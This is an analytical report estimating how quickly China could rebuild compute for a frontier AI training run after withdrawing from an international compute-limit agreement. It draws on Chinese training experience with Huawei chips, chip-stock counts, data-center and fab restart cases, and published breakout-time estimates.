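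Training runs can crash even when every part works. Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BaGuaLu-2*, studied one kind of crash at Tsinghua University. Most large models are now "mixtures of experts", which send each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the model. Occasionally too much text goes to the same experts, and the chips that hold them run out of memory. In a test on 512 chips, this happened in 2.9% of training steps, and each restart took 284 seconds, the time of 16 normal steps. If every crash forced a restart, the run would take nearly 50% longer.

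Operators can avoid the crashes by leaving memory free, but in the test this cut model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into training, from 30% to 24.6%. Zhai and colleagues instead wrote software that adjusts memory use from step to step, and they report an MFU of 35% for a trillion-parameter model on 12,288 chips. The problem comes from the model's design, so it would affect a Chinese cluster whoever made the chips.

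### DeepSeek's failed run

Training a new model from scratch, or pretraining, is much harder on Chinese chips than running a finished one, which is fairly routine by now. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that, after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous that January, Chinese authorities encouraged the company to train its successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI attributes much of the difficulty of using Ascend chips to CANN, Huawei's far less mature counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software.

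The failure is useful evidence because DeepSeek had nearly everything an order from Beijing could supply: some of the best engineers in China, the chips and the manufacturer's help. But the only account of the episode relies on unnamed sources, and neither company has explained what went wrong. The failure may have had more to do with Huawei's software in early 2025 than with its chips.

Software made a large difference in a later project. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a finished model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs. With the published recipe, the chips reached an MFU of only 11.7%. Communication took up 52% of their working time, and in one important type of calculation the arithmetic units sat mostly idle while data moved. The institute's engineers divided the work differently among the chips, moved some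 tasks to ordinary processors and rewrote the slowest code. These changes raised MFU to 34.2%, which is equivalent to nearly tripling the number of chips.

This was only post-training, which adjusts an existing model and needs far less computation than pretraining. The Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips ran the post-training, apparently in the same project (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

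### Models trained wholly on Chinese chips

Much stronger evidence came less than a month later, on June 30, when the food delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model it says it trained from scratch on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) compares the model's size to that of DeepSeek's flagship. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) had already found a growing number of Chinese labs trying out domestic chips for the earlier phases of training.

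The table compares it with two model families from China Telecom. The last column estimates training compute using a standard approximation, which multiplies six by the number of active parameters (the part of the model that works on each piece of text) and the number of training tokens (word fragments).

| Model | Released | Parameters, total (active) | Training text | Chips | Approximate FLOP |
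|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat3, 105B version | December 2025 | 105 billion (4.7 billion) | 15 trillion tokens | Ascend 910B | 4 × 10^23 |
| TeleChat3, largest version | | 1.1 trillion | | 8,192 Ascend | |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | 35 trillion tokens | 50,000, maker unnamed | 1 × 10^25 |
| Xing4.1-Preview | November 2026 | 285 billion (17 billion) | | 8,192 Ascend 910C | |

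The TeleChat3 figures come from RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026) and from Liu, Wang and colleagues' *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), an account by China Telecom and Huawei engineers. The Xing4.1-Preview figures come from Faisal's *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (2026). Faisal calls Xing4.1-Preview the largest openly released model trained entirely on Chinese technology, although LongCat-2.0, which Meituan also promised to release openly, is more than five times its size. China Telecom's researchers redesigned Xing4.1-Preview to suit the 910C, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026). A lab can reduce its trouble with Chinese chips this way, but it gives up some freedom in designing the model.

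Training LongCat-2.0 took about ten times as much computation as the MIRI draft treaty would allow anyone. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* reports that the model never went wrong in a way that forced pretraining to restart from an earlier saved version. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that the model scored above Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on one programming test but trailed them on other tests, in some cases by a wide margin. Outsiders could not download the model at its release, so they could do little to check these claims.

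Meituan did not name the maker of the Chinese chips it used to train LongCat-2.0, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. It was probably Huawei, because the engineers worked on errors in HCCL, Huawei's software for passing data between chips, according to 杨 (2026), *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*.

Some of Meituan's numbers are hard to reconcile. 杨 gives a steady speed of more than a trillion tokens a day, which would complete the run in about five weeks. That speed requires about 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP a second, or 67 trillion per chip if all 50,000 took part. A 910C can do 780 trillion, so the MFU would be 9%, but xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, repeats a figure of over 30%. At 30%, about 14,000 chips would have been enough. Meituan may have used older, weaker chips, or the run may have used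 only part of the cluster. LongCat-2.0 is therefore good evidence that Chinese chips can complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, but weaker evidence that 50,000 of them have worked together on one.

The largest runs elsewhere are much bigger. xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 50 times as much as LongCat-2.0. A run of that size would take more than six months on a Chinese cluster of 100,000 H100e with an MFU of 30%.

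### What Beijing can order

High-speed rail construction went fastest where crews could repeat a standard viaduct, and data halls, substations and cooling plants should also go up fastest where crews can repeat a standard design. State firms could copy one approved design at several sites and move experienced crews from one site to the next, as the railway builders did.

Commissioning a cluster is more like getting the first high-speed trains to run reliably. Liu and colleagues describe one project with thousands of chips. Before the official start, the model's error (the number that training is supposed to reduce) changed differently on two types of hardware. The engineers made every setting identical and compared the results. The first calculation matched, but the corrections then made to the model did not. They recorded the numbers inside the model on both systems and traced the fault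 to a difference in how the software applied weight decay, a routine that keeps the model's parameters small. They generally start with a tiny model on one chip, then add chips and complexity until the fault reappears. Each step depends on the result of the one before, which limits how much a minister can speed up the work.

Adding experienced engineers would help, up to a point. The TeleChat3 report lists 54 authors, 17 of whom work for Huawei, and Huawei cannot send that many engineers to every customer. For a rebuild, Beijing could put specialists from Huawei, Meituan, China Telecom and DeepSeek on one project and make them share their records of past failures, which competing companies have little reason to do now. 杨 reports that Meituan cut its daily failure rate by more than 70% and made training 1.5 times as efficient. A new team with access to that work would not have to repeat all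 of it.

A training cluster also needs far less trial operation than the year a high-speed line usually goes through, because a crashed run doesn't put lives at risk. Operators can start early and fix faults as they appear, losing a few hours each time. Errors that don't stop the run can do more harm, because a chip that returns wrong numbers can spoil weeks of training before anyone notices. Meituan's engineers therefore checked that repeated calculations gave results that were identical down to the last bit.

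A long halt would erode some of this experience. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could still approve runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, enough for the smaller TeleChat3 model, so Chinese engineers could keep their basic skills. But they would get no practice with runs the size of LongCat-2.0, and Huawei would have to release new chips and larger networks without testing them on a frontier run.

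## Estimating the rebuild time

How long a rebuild takes depends first on the size of the training run it has to support. A run the size of xAI's Grok 4 is a reasonable target, since its 5 × 10^26 FLOP was the largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025. The number of chips for such a run is its total FLOP divided by what one chip contributes:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × training time in seconds)

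An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP a second at 16-bit precision. If 40% of this goes into useful training and the run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each H100e contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the run needs about 145,000 H100e.

A training run at the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would need only 290 H100-equivalents. One Huawei CloudMatrix 384 system provides about 300, so China could reach the ceiling with a single system. Training another Grok 4 would take 500 times as much hardware, so an analyst who saw China pass the ceiling would still know little about when it could return to the frontier.

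The estimate of 145,000 H100e could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The best utilization that Chinese teams have reported on large Huawei systems is around 35%, so the assumed 40% is slightly optimistic. But a team that trained at 8-bit precision, which is twice as fast, and reached 50% utilization would need only 58,000 H100e.

### The chips already in China

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the most detailed public count, combining company filings, sales estimates and a simulation of smuggling. The table groups its figures, most of which run to about the end of 2025. The number of smuggled units comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which compares several estimates.

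| Chips in China | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| Nvidia A100, A800 and H800, bought legally | 435,000 | 217,000 |
| AMD chips, bought legally | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Smuggled chips, mostly Nvidia | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Other Chinese chips | 1,195,000 | 204,000 |
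| Total | 4.8 million | 1.8 million |

ChinaTalk adds about 1.03 million H100e that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centers, for a total of 2.8 million (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million). China could not rely on the rented chips for a rebuild, because their owners would probably have to cut off Chinese customers once Beijing left the agreement.

Official statistics give a similar figure for the chips inside China. Trivium China (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia has 277 EFLOPS of AI computing power (an EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second), roughly 17% of the national total, which implies about 1,630 EFLOPS for the whole country. If the statistics count 16-bit operations, as seems likely, this equals 1.6 million H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates 2.8 million H100e, including rented chips, based on the work that Chinese AI firms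 do. This method involves a good deal of guessing, so the close agreement is probably partly luck.

Smuggling is the least certain part of the count. Epoch AI estimates it at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, based on two methods. The first gave about 530,000. It used indictments and news reports, which describe about 280,000 H100e diverted from legitimate buyers, and the researchers' guess that roughly a quarter of all diversion comes to light. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each might sell, which gave about 700,000. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newest. Using Epoch AI's total would raise the stock in China to 2 million.

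Huawei's 2026 production could add as many as 880,000 H100e by the end of this year. However, the count doesn't allow for chips that have burned out, and Nvidia doesn't service smuggled ones. Even so, 1.8 million is more than 12 times what the Grok 4 run needs. The 910Cs alone would provide three times what the run needs, and a cluster works best with one kind of chip.

American export policy could make China's stock of AI chips much larger before any halt began. Three million Nvidia H200s exported in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. China has ordered few H200s so far.

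### Switching sealed chips back on

Nobody has sealed and reopened a frontier cluster, so any estimate of how long it would take is a guess based on ordinary data centers. The best-documented Chinese case is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reconstructs the campus's history from satellite images, partly by checking whether the cooling tower fans are turning. For a building finished this September, it assumes that installing the AI servers takes three months.

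A sealed site would already have its servers, so three months is a reasonable upper estimate for testing the equipment, replacing failed parts and getting the cluster to train again. One month might be enough if the operators had maintained the cooling and network. Inspectors' locks on the chips or the network could add time if Chinese engineers had trouble removing them.

Finding enough chips in one place may be harder. Horinger had about 81,000 H100e in August 2026, with 170 megawatts to power them. Epoch AI expects 104,000 by late December and 141,000 in early 2028. With 81,000, the Grok 4 run would take about 180 days instead of 100. Waiting for more chips would save time only if they were working within 80 days, so the operators might do better to start immediately with the chips they had. That assumes the campus can work as one cluster, which is uncertain because its AI buildings are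 in two zones and contain two generations of Ascend chips.

### Gathering 9,000 lots

If the agreement had dispersed the chips in lots of 16 H100e, China would have to collect about 9,000 lots. Each would contain about 20 Ascend 910Cs or two standard servers with eight H100s each. Trucks collecting 300 lots a day would finish in a month. Beijing could start with lots that held the same kind of chip, though it would need good records of which chips each holder had.

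Preparing the site would probably take longer than trucking in the hardware. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, 145,000 H100e would need about 300 megawatts before cooling. Engineers would also have to rebuild the network, because an owner limited to 16 H100e would have had to take a CloudMatrix system apart.

Four to eight months seems plausible for a rebuild in an empty hall with a working grid connection. The low end matches the 122 days xAI took to set up its Memphis cluster with new servers. The halls the chips came from might still be available, unless their owners had found another use for them.

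Without an existing hall, rebuilding would take much longer. Epoch AI finds that buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation, and it estimates 550 days for a similar building at Huawei's campus in Wuhu. DeepSeek's planned one-gigawatt site in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, has been in the news since this summer and could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. A state that made speed a priority could build faster, but none of these three projects is slow by normal standards.

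### Making the chips again

If the chips were gone, replacing 145,000 H100e would take only two months of Huawei's estimated 2026 output. But output of chips that suit training and contain only Chinese HBM is about 120,000 H100e a year, and at that rate replacement would take 14 to 15 months. At the rate forecast for 2028, just under a million H100e a year, it would take less than two months.

A cold start adds at least five months, the time from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip. Fabs that had kept producing until the day of withdrawal would avoid this delay because they would already have wafers at every stage. After the last chips arrive, three months is again a fair allowance for installing them and getting the cluster working. If a hall is ready, the total from a cold start is about 10 months at 2028 output and 22 months at 2026 output.

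Production growth beyond 2028 would shorten the rebuild time less and less, because the five-month lag and the three months of installation would remain even if the chips took only a few days to make.

### Restarting a closed fab

The known restart times come mostly from accidents and natural disasters. In February 2021 a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, and output took about six weeks to return to nearly normal. A month later a fire damaged a fab at Naka owned by the Japanese chipmaker Renesas. It resumed production after four weeks and reached its old level after three months. The 2011 earthquake had stopped production at the same site for almost three months, and full recovery took about six months.

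All of these fabs still had their staff, and Renesas got help from customers and equipment makers. A Chinese fab reopening after years of closure under an agreement, against the wishes of foreign suppliers, would be in a worse position. The memory maker Fujian Jinhua is a closer comparison. It had barely begun trial production in October 2018 when the US government barred American companies from supplying it. The toolmakers' engineers left within days, and the plant stopped production within months. Epoch AI lists Jinhua among the firms likely to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030, which would be 12 years after the ban.

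Three to six months is therefore a fair estimate only for a fab whose owners had preserved the machines, kept the clean rooms running and retained a core staff. If the machines were gone, China would have to build new plants, and XMC's small HBM line has already taken almost three years.

| Starting point | Rebuild time | What takes longest |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sealed in place | 1–3 months | Testing and repairs, removing controls |
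| Chips dispersed, hall available | 4–8 months | Network and installation |
| Chips dispersed, no hall | 18–24 months or more | Construction |
| Chips destroyed, fabs idle but ready | 10 months at 2028 output, 22 at 2026 output | Memory production |
| Fabs closed but preserved | 13–28 months | Fab restart and memory production |
| Fabs stripped of their machines | More than 3 years, perhaps 10 | Replacing the machines |

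The ranges come from a few cases and some judgment. The last row has the weakest support. Its upper end comes from a remark by Scher and colleagues that rebuilding after decommissioning might take a decade or more.

### Which assumptions matter most

The easiest case to test is the one in which China has to make new chips on idle but working lines. The rebuild time is then five months, plus the number of chips needed divided by monthly output, plus three months for installation. Monthly output is about 10,000 H100e at the 2026 rate and 83,000 at the 2028 rate. The table changes one assumption at a time.

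| Assumption changed | H100e needed | Months at 2028 output | Months at 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145,000 | 10 | 22 |
| Utilization of 30% | 193,000 | 10 | 27 |
| Utilization of 12% | 482,000 | 14 | 56 |
| Run ten times larger | 1,450,000 | 25 | 153 |
| Run nine times smaller | 16,000 | 8 | 10 |
| 5% of existing chips survive | 145,000, of which 54,000 new | 9 | 13 |
| Most experienced staff gone | 145,000 | 16 | 28 |

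The rebuild time depends most on the size of the training run. A tenfold increase over Grok 4 is quite possible, because that model is more than a year old and frontier runs will probably be larger by the day of a halt. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, which implies about 1.2 million H100e for the American site. A 100-day run on all of Colossus 2 would reach 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Grok 4. If China had to match that, it would have little capacity to spare even with its present stock of 1.8 million H100e.

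Better training methods would shorten the rebuild. If they cut the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of three each year, the run would be nine times smaller after two years, and the fixed delays would take up nearly all of the rebuild. The 153 months in the fourth row are unrealistic because output would grow over such a long period, but they show that China could not soon match a much larger run from its present HBM production.

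Utilization of 12% is about what engineers in Shenzhen got from Ascend chips with a published recipe, before they nearly tripled it by rewriting the software. The few people who can do such work can therefore add as much training capacity as a large increase in chip output. The last row includes only their effect on commissioning, and it assumes that a less experienced team needs nine months instead of three. The nine-month figure is a guess. A weak team would probably also get low utilization, and if the run kept crashing, as DeepSeek's did on Huawei's chips, extra hardware might not help at all.

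China would have to lose 92% of its 1.8 million H100e before it had too few for the Grok 4 run. Ordinary wear is unlikely to destroy that many during a halt of a few years. Counting every interruption in Meta's Llama 3 run as a dead chip, which is far too pessimistic, gives a loss rate of 17% a year. Five years at that rate would leave China with about 700,000 H100e. An agreement that relied on destroying chips would therefore require finding nearly all of them.

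### Common errors

Doubling times from one industry are easy to misapply to another. If Huawei's output with Chinese memory doubled every 11 days, as mask production did in February 2020, it would total 145,000 H100e in 53 days. But the first wafer started after the decision would not become a finished chip for another three months. If memory production doubles about every eight months, as SemiAnalysis forecasts, reaching the same total takes nine to ten months, plus the time from wafer to finished chip if production starts cold.

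Chip counts can be almost as misleading. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, roughly ten times the number of H100s required, but each has only 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. A cluster of 145,000 H20s would need almost two years for the Grok 4 run. ChinaTalk points out that the H20's fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at answering users' questions, so the right conversion between the two chips depends on the task.

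Some delays overlap, so adding them all up overstates the rebuild time. Suppose a new hall takes 24 months to build, the chips take 20 months to make at 2026 output, and installation takes three months. Builders can work on the hall while the fabs make the chips, and only installation has to wait for both. The cluster is therefore ready after 27 months, not 47. Faster chip production would not shorten this project, because the hall takes longer than the chips.

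Rebuild times based on output before a withdrawal assume that foreign suppliers keep selling. Total 2026 output suggests that China could replace 145,000 H100e in two months. Counting only output with Chinese HBM suggests more than a year, and even that memory comes from plants full of foreign machines. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. That estimate covers the whole economy, not AI chips specifically, but it suggests that a break in trade would cause Beijing trouble well beyond its data centers.

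Finally, the mask, solar and rail build-outs were all public. Officials announced mask output every few days, foreign customers received the solar panels, and the railways published timetables. Beijing could openly give orders to any factory, bank or province it needed. The growth rates are therefore poor evidence of how fast a secret effort could grow.

### Published breakout estimates

Other writers have estimated how soon a country could catch up after an agreement fails, but they measure from different starting points. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that a country give four months' notice before it withdraws. That figure is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, which took about four months. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt site is 12 months. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement already has the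 chips and is starting on the buildings, and the members need enough time to stay ahead of it. Four months is therefore close to the low end for dispersed chips, longer than restarting sealed chips should take, and much shorter than the time needed to make new ones.

Two other figures describe the gap between American and Chinese models. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. Neither is an estimate of rebuild time, because in both cases China never stopped developing AI.

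*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause that one side secretly breaks. The cheating side starts six months behind and needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because at first 81% of the cheater's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. If it waits until the pause is a year old, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, because its stock of chips has kept growing. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months from the start.

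Gan took the 12-month figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the model's parameters to reproduce it, so it is an input rather than a finding. The decline over time is more informative, but it depends on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months during the pause. If the agreement also froze chip production, the decline would largely disappear.

Gan's times are for research by a country whose hardware is already running, so they cover the part of breakout time after a rebuild. Adding them to the rebuild times above could overstate the total, because researchers could test new methods on a few thousand chips while the main cluster was under construction. If China had to make new chips at the 2028 rate and also needed Gan's 8.6 months of research, the total would be between 10 and 19 months, depending on how much of the research it could do on those few thousand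 chips.

That is still short of the two to three years of warning that *AI breakout time* proposes as a target. Rebuilding the hardware would take that long only if China's fabs had closed, it had no suitable hall, or its HBM production had stayed near the 2026 level. If an agreement left the chips in place, almost all of the warning time would have to come from limits on research and on models.

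*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China agreement, describes an open breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than a covert project. Under the plan, both countries would keep adding computing power while they cooperate, but would prepare in advance to destroy it if the deal collapsed. If that worked, China would need 10 months or more to make new chips after a withdrawal, instead of one to three months to switch the old ones back on. The destruction would have to happen before Beijing could take control of the sites, and it would have to reach well over 90% of the chips in the country.
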